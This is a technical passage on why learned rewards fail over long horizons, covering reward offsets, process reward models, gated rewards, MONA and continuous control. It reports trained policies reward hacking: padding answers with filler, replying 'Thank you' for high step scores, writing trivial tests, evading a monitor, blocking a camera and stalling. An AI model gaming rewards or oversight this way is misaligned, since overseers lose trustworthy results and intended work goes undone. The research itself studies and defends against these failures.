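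A labeller who watched 1,000 episodes of the reference policy would have seen some carts in the first region and very probably none in the second. The reward model would have to extrapolate in the second region, even though the policy made no large change at any step. The cart is an extreme case because nothing pulls it back. A walking robot with a stable gait damps small disturbances, so its states may stay close to those the labeller saw, even when the divergence between episodes is just as large. This is one reason to regularise the states a policy visits as well as its actions.

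### A small average error is not enough

The $2H\epsilon$ bound requires the error to be at most $\epsilon$ at every step either policy might take. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers the average error over the steps in the training data. If that average absolute error is $\bar\epsilon$, and a policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the data does, the policy's learned return is off by at most $HC\bar\epsilon$.

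A reward model that is exact on 99% of the training steps and off by 1 on the rest has an average error $\bar\epsilon$ of 0.01. Over 200 steps of typical training behaviour, the errors add up to at most about 2. A policy that spends its whole episode in the badly scored 1% has a $C$ of 100 and can accumulate an error of 200. The total could be just as large with an average error of 0.0001, if that error came from one step in 10,000 and the policy could stay there. For a fixed $C$, a low enough average error limits the regret, but optimisation and drift of the kind that moved the cart both change $C$, and $C$ is infinite if the policy reaches a state that is missing from the data.

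Even a perfect fit to unlimited comparisons can produce the wrong policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, construct a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better action because it is worth 0.5 on average. A labeller who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing. A reward model that puts the win at 9 instead of 11 reproduces all these comparisons, because they give only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. But under this model the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the learned policy avoids it. In a task that offered this choice 200 times, the reward model would have zero training error and the policy would have a regret of 100.

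Labellers' mistakes help to estimate how much better one outcome is than another, provided that the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, people choose the worse outcome more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of such choices indicates its size.

### A constant that comparisons cannot fix

If a reward model adds the same amount $c$ to the score of every step, clips of equal length all gain the same total. This constant error cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so no number of comparisons between these clips, noisy or not, can reveal it.

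If all episodes have the same length, the offset is harmless, because it raises every policy's return by $Hc$. It matters when a policy can affect the episode's length. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and the time limit is 200 steps. With an offset of 0.1, a competent policy that reaches the goal at step 50 has a learned return of 10 + 5 = 15. A policy that stays near the goal without reaching it collects 0.1 for all 200 steps, or 20. Optimising the learned reward therefore favours the second policy, although its true return is zero.

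Loitering earns more learned reward than reaching the goal when $c(H-T)$ exceeds the value of the goal, where $c$ is the offset added to the reward at each step, $H$ is the step limit, and $T$ is the step at which a competent policy arrives. An offset of 0.067 is enough with a limit of 200 steps, and 0.011 is enough with a limit of 1,000. A negative offset instead favours ending the episode early. If the true reward for walking is 0.05 per step and the model subtracts 0.1, each step of walking has a learned reward of −0.05, so the best policy by the learned reward falls over immediately to end the episode.

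Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on summed reward cannot in general identify the best policy in tasks of variable length. In their example, an agent in a gridworld, a simple maze of square cells, receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes no preference, but it changes the task from reaching the goal to avoiding it. In their experiments with gridworlds whose episodes could end early, the usual method performed catastrophically with both human and simulated comparisons until they applied a correction. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues, among others, gave all their tasks a fixed length.

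This problem does not arise with a reward model that scores single answers, because each episode receives only one score. The problem would return if a developer summed separate scores over the steps of an answer and let the language model control the number of steps.

### When the learned scores are not rewards

The usual training method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it, but Knox and colleagues doubt this. One of their examples compares two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second a small one, so summed reward favours the first. Most people would presumably prefer the second, because they consider where each car is heading.

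Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its actions reduce the return that was still attainable. For a task with no randomness,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return attainable from state $s$. Take the gridworld with −1 per step, and let two clips start five steps from the goal. In one, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips contain a reward of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, and its regret is 4. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a set of comparisons that Knox and colleagues collected through an online labour market, though only for one gridworld delivery task.

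If people judge by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns to approximate the optimal advantage instead of reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024). An action's optimal advantage is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.

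Treating the exact advantage as a reward does little harm, because the best policies are the same as under the true reward. A policy's total reward can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if the policy takes a best action at every step. Planning ahead is also unnecessary, because the action with the highest immediate reward is already a best action.

This removes the need for long-range planning, but errors still add up. If each learned advantage is off by at most $\epsilon$, the highest-scoring action may be worse than the best one by up to $2\epsilon$. A policy's regret over an episode is the expected sum of these shortfalls, so it is again at most $2H\epsilon$.

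An offset causes the same problem if a developer uses these scores as a reward. If the best action in most states scores 0.02 instead of 0, a policy can gain a little by walking in a circle, so it never finishes the task. If every circle loses a little, the policy learns to end the task, whether or not it should. In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, the sign of the best circle's total strongly predicted whether using the scores as a reward did better or worse than taking the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues did not find out what determines the sign.

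Knox and colleagues tested a remedy that lets the comparisons reveal the offset. When an episode ends, the software treats the agent as staying in a final state and earning exactly zero on each further step. A three-step clip can then contain one real step and two of these zero-reward steps. An offset of $c$ per step adds $c$ to that clip's total but $3c$ to an ordinary clip's, so it no longer cancels. Across 30 random gridworlds with simulated preferences, including such clips greatly improved policies trained with the scores as a reward. (One caption in the paper credits the improvement to the method that takes the highest-scoring action. The main text does not, and adding a constant cannot change which action scores highest.) The remedy moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not fully, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode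 often remains.

Developers can therefore guard against the offset by fixing episode length, including episode endings in the comparisons, or choosing actions directly by their scores. The last method is safe only if the scores are advantages, because choosing actions by their immediate rewards would produce a policy that does not account for later rewards.

### How long the clips should be

Longer clips contain more of an action's consequences, so the labeller has less to guess. They also take longer to watch, and each still yields only one comparison. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put a formula to this trade-off. Their method trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They assume that an evaluator judges a clip by its rewards plus an estimate of how well the current policy will do from the last state onwards, and that this estimate is off by at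 most $\nu$. If the evaluator watches $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The first term grows with clip length because the same viewing time yields fewer clips. The second term shrinks because the evaluator is guessing about rewards further in the future, which are discounted more heavily.

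With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\nu$ = 10, $\delta$ = 0.05 and 100,000 steps of viewing, the bound is 10.6 for single-step clips, falls to 9.7 for clips of about 140 steps, and rises to 19 for clips of 1,000 steps. With ten times as much viewing, the best clip length is about 290 steps and the bound there is 3.8.

Assmus and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets and 4,000 random seeds. As the formula predicts, the best clip length rose with the budget. However, a program supplied the preferences, using the simulator's own reward and computing the value of the future from what happened in the rest of the episode. The evaluator's misjudgement therefore came from the randomness of a single continuation. A person's mistaken beliefs about the future might shrink more slowly as clips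 get longer.

They also varied episode length and compared their method, which uses clips, with three that judge whole episodes. The evaluator viewed as many steps as it did with two of those methods, Online DPO and P3O. The third, ZPG, received 25 comparisons per update, while Online DPO and P3O received 45. On each of three simulated robots, at least one clip length outperformed all three whole-episode methods when episodes were longest. On Swimmer, reward per step improved as episodes got longer when the evaluator saw clips, but fell with all three whole-episode methods. Longer episodes therefore do not necessarily make learning from preferences worse if the clips stay short. The experiment did not use a reward model, so it could not measure reward model overoptimisation.

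For methods that do use a reward model, clip length also determines which errors training can detect. Comparisons constrain a clip's total reward, so errors on single steps can be large if they cancel within the clip. Suppose the totals of all 25-step clips that a policy might produce are right to within 0.5. A 200-step episode contains eight such clips, so its learned return is off by at most 4 and the regret is at most 8. If single-step scores were off by up to 0.3, adding up the errors step by step would give a regret bound of 120. The tighter bound holds only if the totals are this accurate for the clips the optimised policy produces, and labellers may never have compared any like them.

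### Errors that remain when the reward is correct

A policy can do badly on a long task even if every reward is right. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action, which is the expected return after taking it. In one-step temporal-difference learning, the algorithm moves each estimate towards the next reward plus its estimate for the following step. If the estimate for the following step is wrong, the error passes back step by step to the start of the episode.

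Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. The reward is −1 per step until the end, and the algorithm receives it without error. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, they compared one-step learning with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before relying on an estimate. The two had similar errors on their training targets, but one-step learning had much larger errors in its estimated values, and these grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

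The same paper reports a similar pattern on simulated robot tasks with datasets of up to a billion steps. Four standard methods, one of them pure imitation, often stopped improving well short of success, and all four failed completely at a task with eight cubes. Summing several real rewards before each estimate substantially improved results on many tasks. On others, including the eight-cube task, only a policy that generated its own intermediate goals made any progress.

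*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value error at the start of an episode is exactly the sum of the one-step errors after it. If those errors average zero and are nearly independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt H$. Learning from several recorded steps at once reduces this accumulation, but any bad actions in the recording then affect the value estimate. They always lower it, so their effects add up in proportion to $H$. Random and selected reward errors differ in the same way, although Xu and colleagues used correct rewards throughout.

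If the errors at each step stay the same size, the $\sqrt H$ rule predicts 2.8 times as much error when the lock grows from 512 to 4,096 states. The measured error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold, so the one-step errors must have become larger, or reinforced one another, as the task got longer.

This is a serious confounder for experiments on reward models. If a policy trained on a learned reward does worse in longer episodes, the cause could be errors in the reward model or errors in the value estimates. A high return under the learned reward suggests overoptimisation, because a policy trained on bad value estimates tends to score poorly even on the learned reward. The most direct check would be to train the same algorithm on the true reward at each horizon. A planner that adds up scores over simulated steps, like Bakshi and Bose's, does not pass errors back through value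 estimates in this way.

### What shortens the effective horizon

Discounting limits how much reward error can add up over a long episode. It multiplies the reward at each successive step by another factor of $\gamma$, so the weights sum to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The regret in discounted return is therefore at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for an episode of any length. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, this bound is 10, whereas the undiscounted bound reaches 100 at 1,000 steps.

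Discounting also weakens the incentive to loiter. In the example with the goal worth 10 and an offset of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the competent policy a learned return of 10.0 and the loitering policy 8.7. Loitering has the higher learned return again once the offset exceeds 0.13. However, discounting also makes the policy neglect real consequences that come late. A goal worth 10 at step 500 is discounted to less than 0.07, so a small reward error near the start can outweigh it.

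Ending an episode early removes opportunities to collect undeserved reward. If the episode stops when a robot falls, the policy can't gain from a reward model that overrates lying on the floor. But early termination also makes a constant offset in the reward harmful, so a developer who ends episodes early has to make sure that the reward model's scores have a meaningful zero.

Corrective feedback interrupts the drift. If someone returned the cart to its usual path every 20 steps, the divergence between corrections would be 0.2 nats instead of 2, and the cart would end each stretch 0.6 standard deviations from where the reference policy would take it. New comparisons of the current policy's behaviour instead extend the reward model's training data to the states that the policy has reached, without reducing the drift itself.

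*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses human corrections during training. The software shows a person where a simulated car or robot arm is heading over the next few steps. If the person foresees a failure, they take over, and the software records a preference for their action over the policy's. It applies this preference to the current state and the next $L$ predicted states, so one intervention also covers states the policy was about to reach.

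Cai and colleagues bound the gap between the policy's performance and the person's with three terms: the difference between the states the policy visits and those in the preference data, how often the recorded correction is wrong for the state to which the software attached it, and the error left by imperfect training. A larger $L$ covers more of the dangerous states, but a correction that is right now, such as steering left, may be wrong ten steps later.

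In driving and robot-arm tests, the method learned faster than an earlier intervention method and needed less effort from the expert. These results come from held-out tests without a person in the loop, so the benefit came from better training data rather than from someone catching mistakes as they happened. The method trains the policy directly on the preferences, so the tests don't show how much the expert's corrections would reduce exploitation of a separate reward model.

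## Step-by-step rewards in long language-model tasks

When a reward model scores only the finished answer, training treats that answer as a single decision. If the answer contains fifty lines of working, a mistake in line 40 lowers the score of all fifty, so it takes many answers to isolate the line that needs to change.

A process reward model gives more specific feedback by scoring every step of the reasoning. Given the problem and the steps written so far, it estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. If training adds up these scores, the horizon becomes the number of steps, and reward errors can accumulate as they do for a robot. A language model can also lengthen the episode by writing more steps, each of which adds another score.

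Process reward models usually learn from correctness labels, not from preference comparisons. People or software can label each step as right or wrong. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024; a different group from Gao, Schulman and Hilton) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This rule also counts a line that only repeats an earlier correct step as correct, because the model can still reach the right answer from there.

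### How filler raises the score

Suppose a process reward model gives the five steps of a solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, which add up to 4.78. The language model then adds ten lines that contain only the word "ready", and each scores 0.15. These scores are sensible, since 0.15 means that a line is probably not a correct step, but they raise the sum to 6.28 without improving the answer. A hundred such lines would raise it to 19.78.

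The reward model ranks every useful step above every filler line, so a test of its ranking would not reveal a problem. But the zero point of its scores is too low. A line scores zero only if the reward model gives it no chance of being correct, and every other line adds to the total reward, even if it is filler.

The scores in this example come from a solution that Gao, Xu and colleagues recorded during training. The language model had learned to keep writing after solving the problem, adding lines such as "ready" and "nothing". These lines scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the model's return reached 146. In their main experiments, a correct final answer earned 5, so 34 lines of filler at 0.15 each would earn more than a correct answer.

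Clip and Delta are two proposed fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the five useful steps earn 0 and each filler line earns −0.75. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and ignores the last step, which the check of the final answer covers. In the sum of these differences, everything cancels except the first step's score, so extra lines don't change the total.

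The main comparison used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Every training run used a rule to check the final answer, and some runs added a learned reward.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.9 |
| Answer check only | 30.6 |
| Answer check and one learned score per solution | 30.6 |
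| Answer check and a learned score for every step | 11.2 |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3 |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7 |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

The 11.2% is the result after one pass through the training data, and accuracy fell sharply in later passes. Using one learned score per solution did no harm, but using one per step cut accuracy to less than half its starting value. The comparison is close to controlled because both reward models started from the same language model. However, their training labels differed, and the policy could vary the number of step scores it received. The experiment therefore shows that an open-ended number of scores is dangerous, which may not apply to tasks with a fixed number of steps.

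The fixes mostly undid the damage, and together they beat the answer check alone by less than one percentage point. With a simpler remedy, a constant penalty for each step, repetition still scored higher than the correct solution in some tests on artificial examples. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for padded answers.

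The problem probably also affects step scores learned from preferences, because comparing solutions with the same number of steps cannot reveal a constant offset in those scores.

### Replacing the sum by the minimum

When a process reward model picks the best of several finished solutions, developers usually rate each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, pointed out that training instead maximises the sum of the step scores, and they replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one then gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. The return stays within the range of a single step score, however many steps there are.

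A solution from the training runs illustrates the difference. Its first three steps discussed how to approach the problem and scored well, but the six steps of calculation that followed contained errors. Training on the sum of the step rewards made the discussion more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, which eventually teaches a model to discuss problems without solving them. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, with the largest decrease for the first mistake.

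Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on human judgements of whether individual steps were correct. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and the average was down to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3% according to the paper. (Its five listed scores actually average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on checked answers.)

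At training step 270, the process reward model's score was still rising, but the share of correct answers fell sharply. The language model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A process reward model of this kind scores each solution step without using the steps that follow, so a harmless remark can earn a high score even when the solution ends there. This happened in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

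The table applies each rule to the five-step solution from the filler example, and to an empty remark that scores 0.98. The last row uses the logarithm of each probability, a form of process reward given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Rule | Five useful steps | The same with ten filler lines | One empty remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 6.28 | 0.98 |
| Sum with Clip (threshold 0.9) | 0 | −7.5 | 0 |
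| Sum with Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.23 | −19.2 | −0.02 |

Using either the minimum or the logarithms of the step scores removes the reward for filler, but it gives the empty remark a higher score than the real solution. A solution with more steps has more chances to receive a low score, so a policy can score well under either rule by attempting less.

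Checking some of the final answers counteracts this. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the best version averaged 53.3% accuracy. Almost all of the gain over using the process reward model alone came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But in another run, with a different base model and doubled process rewards, the checker accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

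Cheng and colleagues say that summing step rewards is the main cause of this kind of reward hacking (earning a high reward in ways the designer did not want), and a later survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), makes the same claim. But models also exploit step rewards that are not summed. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only scores from process reward models. They rated each solution by its last step for one family of reward models and by its lowest-scoring step for another. The policies reached scores above 0.9 but got fewer than 4% of answers right. Under the last-step rule, the language model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. Under the lowest-step rule, it avoided errors by writing very little of substance.

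Tiwari and colleagues describe accuracy as stagnant, not falling, so their result shows a badly inflated score but not necessarily overoptimisation. The experiment shows that removing the sum is not enough when the step scores themselves are easy to exploit. Because both families of reward models were trained to predict correctness, the experiment does not measure how easily a policy could exploit step scores learned from preferences.

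### Gated rewards in software tasks

An agent that repairs software works in turns, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on such tasks. They wrote every reward as a rule and used no reward model.

A patch that passed the tests earned 10 and a patch that failed them earned 0. Submitting without having changed any code earned −1, and never submitting earned −2. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a command that ran, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool. Submitting ended the episode. An agent that couldn't solve the problem lost at most 2 by never submitting, and could earn that back with five more turns of harmless commands. The constant offset in the robot example created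 the same incentive to loiter.

Before this training, the language model submitted something in 47.6% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. After 100 training steps with all the rewards simply added up, it submitted something in 1.4% of attempts, although its total reward had risen throughout. The model often repeated a text-search command until it ran out of turns.

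Sun and colleagues then set the turn rewards to zero if the agent never submitted or submitted without changing any code. With this rule, the submission rate reached 93.8% after 75 steps and was 80.6% after 100.

The agent did not get better at repairing software, solving 0.2% of problems both before and after training. It changed code in 19.6% of attempts at the start and only 22.4% at the peak, so most submissions were empty. A gate stops the agent from collecting turn rewards without meeting the condition, but the agent then learns whatever behaviour the condition and the remaining rewards favour. Here it mostly learned to submit, because the reward for an empty submission was 1 higher than for no submission.

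Exact rules caused this failure, so it can't have come from errors in a learned model's predictions. It applies to learned rewards to the extent that they are also given for each turn and the agent can decide how many turns to take. The experiment doesn't show how large a preference-trained model's errors would be.

### Optimising one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a policy can learn to set up a later error in its own favour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when it takes at least two actions and no single one would be enough. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score. This score is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens.

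For an action $a$ in state $s$, MONA maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. If the approval equals the return that the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals what an expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. As with exact advantages, planning ahead is then unnecessary, but errors in the approval can still add up over an episode. What MONA removes is the incentive to take an action because it will make a later score easier to exploit.

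In one two-step task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, in some cases all with the same expected output, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the policy earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards and were run with ten random seeds each. In a second two-step task, the policy learned to pass on forbidden information without a monitor detecting it under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA.

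The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole and collect nearly twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead they optimised the policy and kept the grid and rewards the same. The agent did the intended task when the horizon was short and blocked the camera when it was long. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the hack.

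Of the experiments in this section, this one most cleanly isolates the effect of a longer horizon. Every move covers a whole square, so the task requires no precision. A flawed reward can therefore become more damaging over a longer horizon even in a purely strategic task. But the experiment varied how far ahead the optimiser looked rather than how long the task lasted, and it used a hand-written reward with a deliberate flaw.

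MONA lowers performance because a policy learns far-sighted strategies only if the overseer recognises their value in advance, so it will miss good strategies that surprise the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that simply lists the expected test outputs, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

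The approval must not depend on the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the policy finish the episode and used its return as the approval, multi-step hacking came back, because the trained policy learned to steer the frozen copy.

None of these tests used human preferences. The rewards came from language-model ratings, test results and rules, and approval in the grid test was computed exactly from a policy known to behave well. Approval learned from preferences would have errors, which a policy could exploit within a single step.

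Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a first attempt at learned approval. In the original project's released results for a neural-network policy, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with exact approval never blocked it and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent had barely learned to push a box, so it had little opportunity to learn the hack, and it remains open whether learned approval would still prevent hacking under full training.

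## Why precise continuous control is hard to reward correctly

A reward for putting a peg into a hole has to distinguish positions a few millimetres apart, whereas a reward for the Camera Dropbox grid does not. There are several arguments that reward models learn such distinctions poorly from human comparisons, and some are stronger than others.

### Close comparisons carry little information

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller picks the better of two clips 73% of the time if their total rewards differ by 1. If they differ by 0.1, the figure is 52.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. Suppose a researcher collects $n$ comparisons with the same difference and wants the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct choices to exclude one half. The interval extends about $0.98/\sqrt n$ to either side, so if $p$ is the true share, the researcher needs

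$$n=\left(\frac{0.98}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives about 18 comparisons for a difference of 1 and about 1,500 for a difference of 0.1. Halving a small difference quadruples the number needed. Even with that many comparisons, the preference would be missed by chance about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes roughly twice as many. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for an entire robot task.

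Labellers may also call a close pair a tie. Training then usually counts half a vote for each clip, which pulls their two scores together. If labellers call a tie whenever they can't see a difference, repeating the comparison adds no information. The difference can only show up indirectly, for example if one of the clips looks better than a third clip and the other does not.

However, a small difference in position can make a large difference in reward. If one clip shows the peg going in and the other shows it catching on the rim, the choice is easy, even if the pegs were only 2 mm apart. The calculation matters when clips end before the outcome is visible, or when many small faults each reduce the reward slightly over a long episode. It applies equally to two chess moves of nearly equal value. A reward model also combines what it learns from different pairs, so it doesn't need 1,500 comparisons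 for every small distinction.

There is some evidence that people give less useful feedback as behaviour improves. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated two-legged robot that was learning to stand, walk or run. They compared policies trained on the majority's choices with policies trained on labels computed from the simulator's reward. After the first round of feedback, when the robot still moved almost at random, the human labels produced better policies. Over the whole feedback period, the two kinds of label did about equally well. After the last round, policies trained on human labels averaged 61%, 80% and 53% of the return of a policy trained directly on the simulator's reward, compared with 96%, 91% and 60% for the computed labels.

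Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy whose behaviour is already close to the target, but their data only partly support this. Agreement between people and the simulator fell in the last rounds for walking but rose slightly for standing, where the performance gap was largest. People may have judged standing by different criteria from those in the simulator's formula.

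### A smooth score blurs a narrow target

Suppose a peg goes into a hole if it arrives within 3 mm of the centre. The true reward is 1 if it goes in and 0 if it doesn't. The reward model has learned that closer is better, but its score varies over about 2 cm. With $x$ as the distance from the centre in millimetres, let the score be

$$\hat r(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\cdot 20^2}\right)$$

| Distance from the centre | True reward | Learned score |
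|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 mm | 1 | 0.99 |
| 6 mm | 0 | 0.96 |
| 20 mm | 0 | 0.61 |
| 40 mm | 0 | 0.14 |

If the reward model's score for placing a peg varies over 20 mm, a peg that misses the hole by 6 mm still gets 96% of the full score. This imprecision does no harm by itself, because the highest score is still at the centre of the hole, but it makes the policy more sensitive to other errors in the model. Suppose that near the hole the model also adds 0.01 for every millimetre the peg lies to the right. The highest score then moves about 4 mm to the right, and the optimised policy misses the hole. If the score varied over 3 mm, the same error would move the peak by only 0.09 mm. The shift is roughly the slope of the error times the square of the width over which the score varies.

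Random errors have a similar effect on an optimiser that chooses among plans. If each plan's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, a plan that misses by 6 mm outscores a perfect one about a quarter of the time, while one that misses by 3 cm almost never does. If most test pairs differed by centimetres, held-out accuracy would be high but would barely measure how well the reward model ranks plans that differ by a few millimetres.

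Too little data could keep the score this blunt. If early pegs land at random on a plate 10 cm square, 0.28% of them land within 3 mm of the centre, which is about four of the 1,400 clips in 700 comparisons. But a neural network can learn a sharp boundary between success and failure if it is trained on enough comparisons of successes with near misses. In the example, the learned scores predict that a labeller will prefer a success to a 6 mm miss only 51% of the time. A labeller who can see the outcome will nearly always prefer the success, so training on each such pair pushes the model towards a sharper score.

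A blunt score also gives a robot little reason to finish the task. If the robot collects the score at every step, holding the peg 6 mm from the centre for 200 steps earns 191 out of a possible 200. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that stopped short in this way. Its reward model estimated task progress from camera images. When each gain in estimated progress was rewarded directly, the robots reached "good-enough" states and stayed there, and success averaged 41.3% over three real tasks. With a formula that removed the incentive to linger, success averaged 85.0%. The faulty formula would reward lingering even if the progress estimates were accurate, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of imprecise estimates.

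### Many small directions to move in

A plan of 20 actions for an arm with seven joints consists of 140 numbers. Suppose a slight change to any one of them raises or lowers the reward model's error by $e$, depending on its direction. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $12e$ (the square root of 140, times $e$). An optimiser that picks the favourable direction for every number gains $140e$. Each change can be too small for a labeller to notice, and the training clips can cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations.

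The same arithmetic applies to a series of 140 yes-or-no choices, so the number of directions alone does not distinguish continuous control. Continuous actions differ because the optimiser can make each change arbitrarily small. Some of these changes will have no effect on the task, so they inflate the score without lowering the true return.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a policy optimises an apparently accurate reward model for continuous control. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced behaviour of varying quality by replacing between none and all of expert policies' actions with random ones. They then compared every pair among 324 recordings (52,326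 comparisons) and used the true reward to label them without mistakes.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, which was much more successful at the task. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45.0 and a true return of −42.7, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. The training algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, and the problem was the reward itself. Because the table compares finished policies, it doesn't show whether the true return rose before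 it fell.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the policy extended this pattern to speeds beyond those in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds from the reward model, performance improved greatly. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction and kept doing so after it had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

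These failures fit the argument about directions that the data never covered. They are poor evidence for the argument about narrow targets, because the arm was spinning rather than missing its target by 3 mm. Uninformative close comparisons cannot explain them either, because the labels were perfect.

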